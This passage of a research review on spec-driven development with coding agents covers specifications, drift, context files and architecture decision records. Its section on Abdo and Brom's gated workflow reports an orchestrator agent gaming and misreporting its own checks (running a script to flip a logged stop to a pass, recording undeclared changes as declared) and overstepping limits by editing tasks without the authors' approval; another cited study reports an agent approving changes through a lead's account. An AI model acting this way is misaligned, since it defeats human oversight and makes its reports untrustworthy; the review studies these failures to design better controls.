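The specification's format made little difference. On 50 programs with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent passed 55.9% of tests without a specification, 60.7% with a free-form one, 61.7% with one in OpenSpec's format and 62.6% with one under six plain headings. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, by contrast, first drafts depended heavily on the template. People in that experiment could see from the headings which rules to think about, whereas the exploring agent in this study had the same instructions on what to investigate for every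 format.

Some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the specification, since working in two stages cost between 48% and 130% more. Chen and colleagues reply that every single-agent run stopped on its own, well before its limit of 1,000 steps. That shows that a higher limit would not have helped, but a second agent told to keep exploring, or to compare the finished program with the original, might have done just as well without writing a specification.

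ProgramBench also differs from most software projects because any question about how the new program should behave can be answered by checking the original. Someone building a new online shop has no original to check, and has to decide how refunds should work. These results therefore apply best to projects that replace an existing system.

### Better and worse specifications in open-source projects

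Experiments like these last minutes or hours. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term evidence in 114 maintained open-source projects that use specifications to guide coding agents. EPIC is a set of 40 writing practices that they drew from the best of these specifications.

The study scored each project's specifications from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, such as clear wording, completeness and consistency. It then compared the top third of projects with the bottom third, using between 100 and 109 projects depending on the measure. All the projects had specifications, so the study compares good specifications with poor ones and does not cover projects without any.

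Bug fixes made up a median of 11.8% of commits (saved changes to the code) in the top third, 20.0% in the middle third and 20.4% in the bottom third. The share did not fall steadily as quality rose, since almost all of the difference was between the top third and the other two.

For other signs of code quality, Claudino and colleagues ran SonarQube, a tool that reads source code and flags suspicious patterns. The results were mixed:

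- **Bugs:** The top third had 0.235 per thousand lines and the bottom third 0.248, which is not a significant difference. Across all the projects, however, higher scores went with slightly fewer bugs.
- **Vulnerabilities:** The top third had about half as many as the bottom third (0.092 against 0.178 per thousand lines), but there was no significant trend across all the projects.
- **Complexity:** The code in the top third branched about 15% less for its length, and this result held in both comparisons.

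SonarQube probably wouldn't flag the repeated refund, because no single line of the code looks suspicious. So even a convincing drop in these bug counts would not show that good specifications prevent whole-system flaws.

More importantly, the projects differed in much more than their specifications. The top third had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third. A project with more people may have more time to write specifications and review code. Its share of commits that fix bugs can also fall without any improvement in quality. Suppose a small project has 100 commits, of which 20 fix bugs. If new contributors add 70 commits for new features, the share that fix bugs falls from 20% to 11.8%.

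Claudino and colleagues acknowledge that larger teams may invest more in their specifications, and that clear specifications may also attract contributors. They did not control for team size or other differences between projects, and they treat the results as hypotheses for later studies. The figures are consistent with better specifications leading to better code, but also with well-staffed projects being better at both.

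### What practitioners report

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released their own specification tool, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 active public code repositories. The repositories show what specifications contain and who edits them, but not whether specifications help, so the findings on benefits come from the interviews and Reddit.

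Most participants said specifications made agents more reliable. Tool users reported better code, less debugging, and agents handling longer tasks with less supervision. Tool makers talked more about what specifications give the agent, such as context that persists between sessions. A few participants saw no benefit, and one of them found direct prompting much better than detailed plans.

Several participants recognised a serious weakness in these reports. Models improved quickly while people were adopting specifications, so the worse results a developer remembers from a year earlier may be due to a worse model. One participant credited the models with most of the improvement. The volunteers were probably also more enthusiastic about specifications than developers in general.

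One team tried to measure the effect of specifications and reported on Reddit, after months of use, that "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Working with specifications also took more time and tokens. A single post without published data is weak evidence that specifications fail, but its writer had compared them with direct prompting, which most people who reported a benefit had apparently not done.

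In the few organisations where developers shared specifications with colleagues in other roles, some participants said the specifications also helped people understand one another. One product owner told a participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing." Teams made up only of developers noticed little change. For flaws like the missing store-credit policy, better understanding between colleagues could matter more than any effect on the agent.

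### The document or the thinking behind it

Writing a specification might improve the code even if the agent never saw it. The developer has to decide what the software should do, and may notice gaps along the way. The developer can then give better instructions and judge the result more carefully. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this could explain much of the benefit of specifications over casual prompting. Several of their participants said that drafting a specification with an agent had clarified their aims, and one reads the agent's draft while asking, "is that what I want?"

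The two explanations lead to different advice. If the benefit comes from thinking, a developer could get most of it from any serious planning before the agent starts, including the plan modes that many coding agents have. The developer would lose that benefit by approving the agent's draft without reading it. If the benefit comes from the document, it matters less who writes the document, as long as it is correct and the agent uses it.

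The existing studies cannot separate the effect of having a specification from the effect of the thinking that goes into writing it. In the 72-person experiment, the detailed group both thought harder and had a better document, and Onagh and Nayebi say their result includes the effect of planning and reflection. Participants who repeated more of their specification in their prompts failed fewer tests (14.06 against 19.46). This is weak evidence that the document itself helped, because the detailed group also repeated more of theirs, so the comparison partly reflects the difference between the groups. The gap was also not significant once the researchers allowed for the task, prompting effort and experience.

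No person takes part in the agent studies, and their results differ. In Spec Kit Agents, the specification started from the same short request as the direct version, and without checks it hardly helped. In SpecFirst, the exploring agent found out things about the program that the coding agent would otherwise have missed, and the code improved. A specification may help when it gives the coding agent information it would otherwise lack, which can come from a person's thinking or from investigating a running program. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different tasks, models and measures.

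Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether specifications help because writing them makes developers think or because the agent can read them. Three groups of developers would do the same tasks. One would write a specification and give it to the agent, another would write one but keep it from the agent, and the last would write none. If the first two groups did equally well and both beat the last, the benefit would come from thinking. If only the first group did better, it would come from the document. The researchers would repeat the tasks with several versions of a model to see whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

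A fourth group could use specifications that an agent had written and no person had read, which would measure the document's effect without the developer's thinking. To test for whole-system flaws, the experiment would also need tasks with several connected parts and hidden tests that run those parts together.

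## Keeping the code and the specification in agreement

A correct specification protects a system only while the code matches it. In about half of the failed tests that Chen and colleagues examined, the specification was right and the agent's code did not follow it. Code that matches at first can also stop matching after later changes.

### Drift and decay

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish implementation drift from specification decay with an example about login sessions. Suppose a specification requires a session to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60 minutes instead, that is implementation drift. If the agent sets it to 30 and the team later changes the code to 60 on purpose, without updating the specification, that is specification decay. The mismatch is the same in both cases, but the team fixes drift by correcting the code and decay by updating the specification.

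People who described drift on Reddit blamed the model or their own instructions, and responded by adding previously unstated conventions to instruction files. Interviewees who had seen decay blamed incomplete or unconnected specifications, and either put less into each specification or linked the specifications together.

A change to one feature can make another feature's specification out of date, which can hide a whole-system flaw. One interviewee warned that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". Suppose the shop's refund specification relies on the 30-minute session limit to stop a passer-by from issuing refunds at an unattended computer. A developer who extends sessions to 60 minutes may update the login specification but not the refund one. The reviewer then sees that the code matches the login specification and may miss the effect on refunds.

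### What teams keep

Agarwal and colleagues found three ways of treating a specification once the agent has built the feature. Some teams keep updating the specification so that it describes what the system should do now, as in Böckeler's spec-anchored variant. Most of the interviewed tool makers did this.

Other teams keep an accumulated change record, in which they write a new specification for each change and leave the old ones alone. This preserves the order in which the design developed, and the old specifications don't have to be updated because they only describe what the team wanted at the time. But no single file describes the current system. A person or an agent searching the project's files might find the specification that set a limit at 30 minutes, and would have to know that a later one raised it to 60.

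A few interviewees discarded the specification after implementation. A discarded specification can't become outdated, but the intent is lost unless developers record it elsewhere. These interviewees recorded it in an issue tracker, notes in each code folder or acceptance tests.

Among the tools, OpenSpec keeps both a living specification and the change records, Kiro keeps a living specification for each feature, and Spec Kit leaves the choice to the team. Even a complete set of change records may not explain the design. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents draft most of these records, which usually describe what changed but not why.

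### What the repositories show

In the 266 repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined, 81.5% of the specification files had a single recorded commit. This doesn't show that most teams write a specification once and forget it.

More than half of the files were archived OpenSpec change records, which nobody is supposed to revise, and 95.4% of those had one commit. These archived records account for roughly three fifths of all single-commit files. Among OpenSpec's living specifications, 47.4% had one commit and 30.2% had three or more.

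Commit counts also understate revision. The researchers' histories do not follow a file when it moves, and OpenSpec moves every completed change into an archive folder, so the count omits commits made before the move. Developers also often combine several edits into one commit. But a recorded revision may only correct a typo. A file with one commit might describe a feature that has never changed, and most of these projects had used specifications for less than a year. Measuring decay would require checking whether the code's behaviour had changed while the specification had not, which nobody has done for these repositories.

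A better reason to expect specifications to go out of date is that many contain implementation detail. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% do, based on a language model's judgments of a sample of 1,000. Three quarters of those name classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. "The function `checkSession` in `login.js` ends the session after 30 minutes" becomes false as soon as a developer renames the function, even though customers notice nothing, while "A session expires after 30 minutes" stays true until somebody changes the policy.

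Interviewees added such detail when they doubted the agent's ability or when the agent could not have worked out a fact for itself, such as how an internal system reports errors. The same detail may therefore help the agent now but mislead it later. Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping the required behaviour in the living specification and marking implementation sections as belonging to one change. That seems sensible, though they inferred from the nature of implementation detail that it goes out of date faster, and did not measure this.

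### What a consistency check can't decide

A team can look for disagreements by having an agent regularly compare the specification with the code, or by running end-to-end tests on every change. Some interviewees had built such checks themselves, mainly to catch decay. The tools' own checks mostly run when a change is finished, and Agarwal and colleagues could not establish whether any tool checks again later.

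A check can find that the specification limits sessions to 30 minutes and the code allows 60, but it can't determine which is wrong. That depends on what the team wants now, which may not be recorded in either file. If a change record from last month raises the limit to 60, the specification is probably out of date. Without such evidence, a person has to decide. An agent told only to "make them match" might leave sessions longer than the team wants or undo a deliberate decision.

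Checks can also miss disagreements. If the specification only requires sessions to expire "after a reasonable time", an agent can accept both 30 and 60 minutes as consistent with it. One tool maker reported that a verification command run by an agent worked about half the time.

### Written rules and a gated workflow

Drift matters more because agents do not reliably follow what they read. The best measurements are for context files, which agents read as ordinary text, much as they read specifications. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditionally worded ones 64.2% of the time. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% whatever the wording.

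*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of context files with 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not. But the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed, so an average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether agents will follow any particular rule.

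Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied what happens when a whole system of controls consists of such instructions. Their workflow for Claude Code takes each feature through a decision record, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. It has four main controls:

- The user approves each document before the next stage begins.
- A reviewer agent compares each document with a fixed list of defects for that stage, such as an acceptance criterion that depends on somebody's opinion.
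- An executor agent receives one task at a time and a list of the files it may change.
- After each block of tasks, the main agent, called the orchestrator, makes an inventory of the project folder and compares it with one from the start of the round. If a file has changed that no completed task listed, the orchestrator must stop.

Abdo and Brom used the workflow on nine features in seven projects. Four of the features were software, and the others were books, a research dossier and the paper itself. The orchestrator recorded 247 block checks and flagged undeclared changes in 11 of them, but the check stopped the work in only four of those 11.

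| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud-storage program that synchronised the folder | 6 | The check stopped the work three times. Twice it stopped because a task had failed, and once the orchestrator deleted the files and then paused. |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | The work continued. |
| A command that verified a task | 1 | The work continued. |
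| The executor, which ran an extra syntax check | 1 | The check stopped the work. |

Most of these changes look harmless, and the executor left only one undeclared change in the project folder. Abdo and Brom cannot say whether the file lists were responsible, because they had no comparison without them. They cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues that tested Claude Code, using the model GLM-4.6, with and without a statement of the permitted scope in the prompt. The agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Written limits are worth having, even though agents sometimes ignore them.

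### Why the orchestrator was the weak point

Under the stop rule, any undeclared change was supposed to end the round. But the orchestrator ran the comparison, interpreted the result, wrote the log and decided whether to continue, and it usually continued when it had a choice.

In one project, the orchestrator logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later without hearing from the authors. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as declared. On at least three occasions, it took a new starting inventory that included changes made outside any task. The 11 flagged checks are therefore a minimum.

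The reviewer also depended on the orchestrator. It found at least one blocking defect in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, though nobody verified how many of these defects were real. In one case the reviewer objected that nobody had approved four new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to the executor within two minutes, without asking the authors. It also added its own text to 39 of the 81 recorded review requests, including claims that it had already fixed earlier problems, which undermines the point of using a separate reviewer.

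Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code helped to analyse logs it had written. These are good reasons to distrust the exact counts, but weaker reasons to distrust the main finding, because it is unflattering to the workflow.

Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the inventory and stop the work in a way the agent cannot override. They have not tested this. A program that applied the rule strictly would have stopped the work six times because of the cloud-storage program, and a team might well have switched the checking program off. Abdo and Brom propose declaring such outside programs in advance and comparing file contents instead of dates and sizes.

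### Controls that the agent cannot edit

Abdo and Brom take their view of enforcement from Hartman's *Introducing Consort* (2026), which distinguishes three modes. The first is persuasion, where the rules are instructions that the model may ignore. The second is front-loaded structure, where people put effort into a good specification and plan, then largely trust the agent to build from them. Hartman places Spec Kit in this mode. The third uses controls that the agent works under but cannot edit. Abdo and Brom's workflow relies almost entirely on persuasion. The one exception is that Claude Code itself prevents the reviewer from changing files.

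Consort, Hartman's own tool, uses the third mode. A conventional program, not a language model, decides which step comes next, and a person has to approve each decision before the work advances. After approval, Consort freezes the specification and the list of tests for the current piece of work and stores a hash of them, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. It also flags any attempt to delete or weaken a test, and it records a success only when the tests have passed against a temporary copy of a real database.

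An agent that can edit both the code and the specification can hide drift by rewriting the specification to match what it built. Freezing the specification means the agent has to change the code instead. But any mistake in the specification also stays until people revise it for the next piece of work, and the specifications of other features can still become outdated.

Hartman compares Consort with four other frameworks, but only by their design. Hartman says the claim that stricter enforcement produces better code is a hypothesis for a future experiment.

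### Measured comparisons

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers used agents to translate a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. In one arrangement, an author agent wrote code, a reviewer agent checked it, and a program called CodeScribe limited how many steps each could take. The researchers reproduced this loop in Claude Code, where the limits were only instructions in the prompt. Abdo and Brom report from this study that loops with limits only in the prompt exceeded them, with one reaching 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

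This is good evidence that a program enforces a numerical limit better than a prompt does. It is weaker evidence about specifications, because the limit was on the amount of work, not on what the code did. The two arrangements also differed in other ways, such as how they managed the model's context. Dhruv and colleagues found that CodeScribe's loop cost about a third as much per file as a workflow with many agents. That saving does not isolate the effect of enforcement either, because the many-agent workflow had a different structure.

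*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that extracted a specification from an existing website. An agent then had to rebuild the site by working on one failing test at a time. This rule was written down, but nothing enforced it. A weaker model built placeholders for all eight pages, although six had no test, and then reported that it had found no ambiguities. Fawcett responded by adding a hook, a small program that runs automatically before an agent's action and can block it.

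Fawcett later discovered that the hook in the released tool had crashed every time it ran. The coding tool treated the crash as a minor error and let the agent continue, so the hook had blocked nothing. Separate hooks in Fawcett's test setup did block some edits, but an agent could have bypassed them by changing files through the command line. Fawcett has withdrawn the claim that the tool mechanically enforced the rule. Anyone who installs a hook can test it by breaking the rule on purpose.

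Human approval has a similar weakness if the agent can act as the human. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change. In 71 of 263 merged changes, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

Controls may work as intended and still miss code that contradicts the specification. An agent could write code that makes sessions last 60 minutes, in a file it has permission to edit, while the frozen specification still requires 30. The file inventory and hash checks would both pass. A test that waits 31 minutes and then tries to use the session would catch the fault, if its author read the specification correctly. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

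## Recording architecture decisions

A specification usually leaves out why a team chose one design over another and what requirements that choice places on later work. Because of the shop's retry rule, every later task had to be safe to run twice, but nobody wrote that down. Teams use architecture decision records to keep this kind of information.

### What a record contains

Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a blog post laid out as an ADR. He describes a text file of one or two pages about a single decision that affects a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques or general qualities such as speed. It has five parts:

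- **Title:** a number and a short noun phrase.
- **Context:** the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language.
- **Decision:** what the team will do, in sentences that begin "We will".
- **Status:** proposed or accepted, and later perhaps deprecated or superseded.
- **Consequences:** everything that follows from the decision, including the drawbacks.

The team keeps its records in the same repository as the code. When it reverses a decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded but keeps the old text. Nygard wanted the records to help newcomers who find a decision puzzling. Without the reasons, they can only accept it blindly, which can preserve a decision that no longer makes sense, or change it blindly, which can break something the decision was protecting. The source code rarely helps because, according to the documentation template arc42, developers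 can often see a decision there but not the motivation for it.

Nygard also expected the consequences of one record to become the context of later ones. The shop lacked this link between its queue and its refunds.

An ADR overlaps with several other texts that a project may contain:

| Text | Example from the shop | When circumstances change | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | "We will rerun tasks that time out, because staff keep restarting them by hand." | The team writes a new record. | When it searches for the record or another file points to it |
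| Specification | "The shop pays each approved refund at most once." | The team edits or replaces it. | When it works on that feature |
| Context file | "Run all the tests before you finish." | The team edits it. | In every session |
| Commit message (the note saved with a change) | "Add job queue with three retries." | It stays as it is. | When it searches the project's history |

### A record for the retry queue

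The shop's developer could have written this record along with Change 1:

> **ADR 4: Automatic retries for background tasks**
>
> **Context:** Resizing product photographs sometimes times out when the server is busy. Staff have to notice the failure and start the task again.
>
> **Decision:** We will rerun a task that times out, up to three times.
>
> **Status:** Accepted.
>
> **Consequences:** Staff no longer restart tasks by hand. A task that keeps timing out can use four times as much server time. A task may time out after it has done its work, so every queued task must be safe to repeat.

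Anyone who reads the last sentence while moving refunds onto the queue has an obvious reason to ask whether a refund can safely run twice. It can't, because the refund function pays before it records anything. The developer can fix this before any customer is paid twice and receives 160 pounds for a jacket.

But the record can only prevent the flaw if the developer, the agent or the reviewer reads it while making or reviewing Change 3, and neither the task nor the diff mentions it.

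The record also depends on the writer's foresight. The reviewer of Change 1 was thinking about photographs and might have written down only the extra server time. A "Consequences" heading at least prompts the writer to consider what future tasks will have to do because of the queue.

A comment in the file where the program adds tasks to the queue, such as "Tasks must be safe to repeat, see ADR 4", is an easy way to make agents more likely to see the decision. An agent that moves refunds onto the queue will probably open that file.

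### How records reach an agent

A coding agent starts each session without memory of earlier ones. It works from its model's training, the context file, the task, and whatever it reads during the session. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics. One participant compared an agent's own memory to that of "a one-day fly", and architecture decision records (ADRs) came up as a way to give agents memory across sessions.

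The team can copy a decision into the context file, put a pointer to the record there, or rely on the agent to search for it. Copying is the surest way to make the agent see the decision, and many teams already do something like it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a survey of 2,303 context files, of which 68.1% covered architecture. But copying a hundred records into one file would make the important ones hard to pick out. The same paper cites McMillan's finding that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

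A rule copied into the context file may also carry more weight than the same rule in an ADR. Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI pass the context file to the model as an instruction. Anything the agent opens itself arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text planted in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. An ADR that the agent finds by searching would presumably rank lower too.

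Abdo and Brom saw lessons carry over between features in two of their seven projects. When they archived the first feature of one project, the agent proposed eight entries for a permanent memory file, and they approved three. The next feature's decision record, specification and plan all cited the approved entries, probably because the agent's instructions required it to check that file.

### What context files change

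Researchers have tested context files much more than ADRs, and three controlled studies come closest to measuring whether written guidance helps an agent. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects that had context files, and on 300 tasks from 11 popular ones that did not. The agents attempted every task both without a context file and with an agent-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

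*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, drawn from three projects. The agents had no context, the full context file, or topic pages they could open as needed.

| Study | Effect on success | Effect on time or cost |
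|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Up 2.4% with developers' files, down 0.5% and 2% with generated ones, none of it significant | Cost up 20% to 23% with generated files and up to 19% with developers' files |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 28.6%, median output tokens down 16.6% |
| Khatri | No measurable difference | Mostly no difference |

None of this shows that context files make agents more successful. Developers' files outperformed generated ones in Gloaguen and colleagues' study (p = 0.038), but that was one of four comparisons and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Khatri's study is too small to support firm conclusions. In its own simulation, the design missed a true difference of 30 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

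Studies of context files have found conflicting effects on cost. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, and chose projects whose context files covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. An agent may finish such changes faster if it doesn't have to explore the project first. Median total token use in their study hardly changed, however, so the time savings are clearer than any cost savings. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents with context files ran more tests and read more files, which is more thorough but also more expensive.

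Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed specific instructions in context files well. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But general overviews of the project, which model makers recommend, did not help agents find the relevant files sooner. The researchers advise people to write context files themselves and include only what the README (a project's introductory document) leaves out.

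One of Khatri's projects shows why context files should include facts that aren't obvious. Its file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt. With it, Claude Code ran the suite 2.44 times and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri treats this result as exploratory, since it comes from only a handful of tasks. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code" helped most. By these standards, "every queued task must be safe to repeat" is a good candidate for a context file because it is a specific constraint that an agent couldn't easily work out from the code.

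These studies provide little evidence about whole-system flaws, though. Khatri, like Gloaguen and colleagues, counted a task as successful if its tests passed. An ordinary test of Change 3 would have passed, so an agent that followed the retry rule would have scored no better than one that ignored it.

Khatri inspected the near misses and concluded that agents failed for lack of skill rather than lack of knowledge. In one case, the correct solution renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent's solution waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri counts this as a poor choice of pattern. But if a team had already chosen early renewal elsewhere, the agent could have learned this from an ADR. The boundary between skill and knowledge is less clear for design choices than for programming errors.

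Results are more favourable in studies that measure design. In the small Sonnet 4.6 trial, agents scored far better for adherence to the intended architecture when the prompt described it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study by Cervantes and colleagues in which an architecture document made generated code conform better to the design. It is less clear whether the reasons for a decision need their own section. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* starts from the hypothesis that agents write better code when structure, constraints and rationale are separate, and structured descriptions apparently helped weaker models most.

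### When the guidance is out of date

Agents follow specific instructions, so a wrong one can do real damage. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the context file prescribed another. For example, the code might report progress through a logging library while the file specified `print`. Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project, working from requests that did not mention conventions.

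In the 160 of 320 runs that had no further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file most of the time. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

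In the other half, one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%. Nothing was rewritten, every test passed, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the ranking of instructions above tool output. Their result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since an agent that obeys any clear instruction would respond to the sentence the same way. Following the file is also a reasonable guess, because a team that has just adopted logging might write the rule first and convert the old code later.

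That possibility is a reason for caution about the extra sentence, because Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was outdated. Suppose the shop decides to store prices in whole pence because fractions of a pound cause rounding errors, but most of its code still uses fractions. An agent told to follow existing code would copy the old mistake. Asking the agent to report each conflict looks safer than always following one source, though Xu and Wu did not test the two halves of their sentence separately.

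When the code conflicts with an ADR, the ADR's date, status and reasons may show which is out of date. A bare line in a context file rarely gives enough information to tell. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a census of 22,854 popular repositories in which 74% of the directives for agents gave no reason. The ADR's status has to be correct, though. If the team replaces ADR 4 and forgets to mark it as superseded, an agent that finds it has no warning that it no longer applies.

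How often the problem arises depends on what the guidance describes. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed since they were created. As with specification decay, that alone doesn't make them wrong. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in context files and estimates that only 2.2% were real errors. Developers also fixed 61% of the mentions that became outdated, mostly in the commit that made them so. A missing folder is easy to notice, but a convention or a reason can go out of date without leaving any such trace. Dependency rules, which limit what one part of the program may use, were less accurate than file paths.

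### Checking the code against the records

A team could have a model compare the code with its records, so that nobody has to remember to open them. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tried this on 980 ADR files from 109 large open-source projects. The files contained 1,317 decisions that the researchers treated as accepted. For each decision, a program retrieved the five code snippets whose meaning seemed closest to it. A first model then classified the decision in one of three ways:

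- The snippets give clear evidence that the code follows the decision.
- The snippets contradict the decision or show no trace of it.
- Nobody could judge the decision from code, for example because it concerns costs or how the team works.

Three other models received the same material along with the first model's answer, and independently judged that answer. The researchers then checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand.

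| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 (first model) | 7.6 | 91.1% |
| Qwen3 | 14.8 | 90.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.2 | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 82.9% |

Marco-o1 found 88% of the violations in the sample, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. It recognised only 69% of the decisions that nobody could judge from code.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would protect a real system. The human experts judged the answers from the same five retrieved snippets that the models saw, so if a violation was outside those snippets, experts and models could wrongly agree that the code was fine. The method also counts a decision as violated if the snippets show no trace of it, although the code that follows it may be elsewhere. The researchers treated records marked "proposed" as accepted, so some reported violations may concern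 decisions that the team never made.

At least one model was wrong in 92 of the 305 cases. Of these, 42% involved infrastructure and deployment decisions, such as how to package the program or which cloud settings to use. The pipeline loaded files written in common programming languages and probably left out many of the configuration files that would have settled these cases. Another 17% involved interactions between modules, where the models had trouble following a process through several steps.

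The refund flaw belongs in this last group. A search for code resembling ADR 4 would probably return the queue and perhaps the photograph task. To detect the violation, a model would also need to be given the refund function and infer that the provider can pay without replying.

All four models are tiny by current standards, and a current agent can search the whole repository instead of reading five snippets, so it would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But greater ability won't help with a decision that depends on facts outside the repository, such as a contract with the payment provider.

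### How many teams keep records, and whether it helps them

Few projects kept ADRs before coding agents arrived. Buchgeher and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories and by January 2022 had found 921 with at least one ADR. About half of these had five or fewer. Su and colleagues drew their sample from this work. Use was rising slowly, and it may have sped up since because practitioners are interested in using ADRs as a memory for agents. Use could also be quite different in private company code.

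The evidence that ADRs help human developers is mostly testimony. Nygard reported that six to ten developers had joined projects with ADRs within about three months, and that all of them valued the context the records gave. In a report for the Agile Alliance, Michael Keeling and Joe Runde describe an IBM team that learned about ADRs while it had "a major knowledge problem". Runde had spent his first two months working through requirements and chasing people for answers. Their account explains why a team would want records, but it has no comparison group.

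*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which undergraduates used Nygard's template and a later one, MADR, to write ADRs. Nygard's had the higher overall score, which supports keeping records simple. But because every participant had a template, the experiment can't show whether recording a reason leads to better decisions later.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* makes a more indirect argument. It cites research showing that architecture documentation mainly helps newcomers and points out that an agent is a newcomer in every session. The analogy is reasonable, but human newcomers ask questions when a record puzzles them, while an agent may carry on without asking.

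### When an agent writes the record

Keeping records takes time, and people increasingly leave the writing to AI tools. Participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion described drafting architecture decision records as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI in architecture work, but they insisted that people should judge the reasons behind a decision.

That condition is easy to violate. An agent that drafts ADR 4 from the diff can see that the queue reruns tasks three times, but not that staff were tired of restarting photograph jobs or that nobody considered tasks involving money. It might write "We will retry failed tasks to improve reliability", which sounds like a reason but would fit almost any queue. A later reader may take this for the team's actual thinking, so in one respect it is worse than a blank section.

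A tool can draft better records when its source contains the reasons for the decisions. *GADR* (2026) describes a tool that extracts ADRs from meeting transcripts. Fifteen participants from five student groups assessed the results and agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 assessments. But one participant noted that the group had only discussed a Python script as a possibility. Members of another group disagreed about a record that seems to have described a more definite architecture than they had adopted. These errors matter because later developers and agents may treat whatever an ADR contains as settled.

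In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the agent interviews the user, one question per message, before it writes anything. The resulting record covers one decision, the alternatives the user rejected, the consequences, and an observable event that should prompt a review. For ADR 4, that event could be "someone wants to queue a task that moves money". The user has to supply the reasons, but a hurried user can still accept whatever the agent suggests. Van Heesch and colleagues' participants worried about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of human understanding when people accept AI-assisted decisions without thinking them through. Well-written records would hide that loss if nobody had thought about them.

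### Decisions that nobody noticed

Developers can't write an ADR for a decision they don't know was made. If a developer tells an agent to "add a job queue", the agent has to choose how long a task may run, whether to retry it and how often. Each choice can look like an ordinary detail in the diff but later constrain the rest of the system, as the retry rule did.

Konrad and colleagues claim that agents now make architectural decisions without review. Their evidence is thin, but it's easy to see how this could happen. One participant in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion asked Claude whether a component should become a separate service. After a short exchange, Claude agreed and made the change. The participant knew about the decision and was pleased with it, but a colleague who saw only the finished code would not know which alternatives, if any, the participant and Claude had considered.

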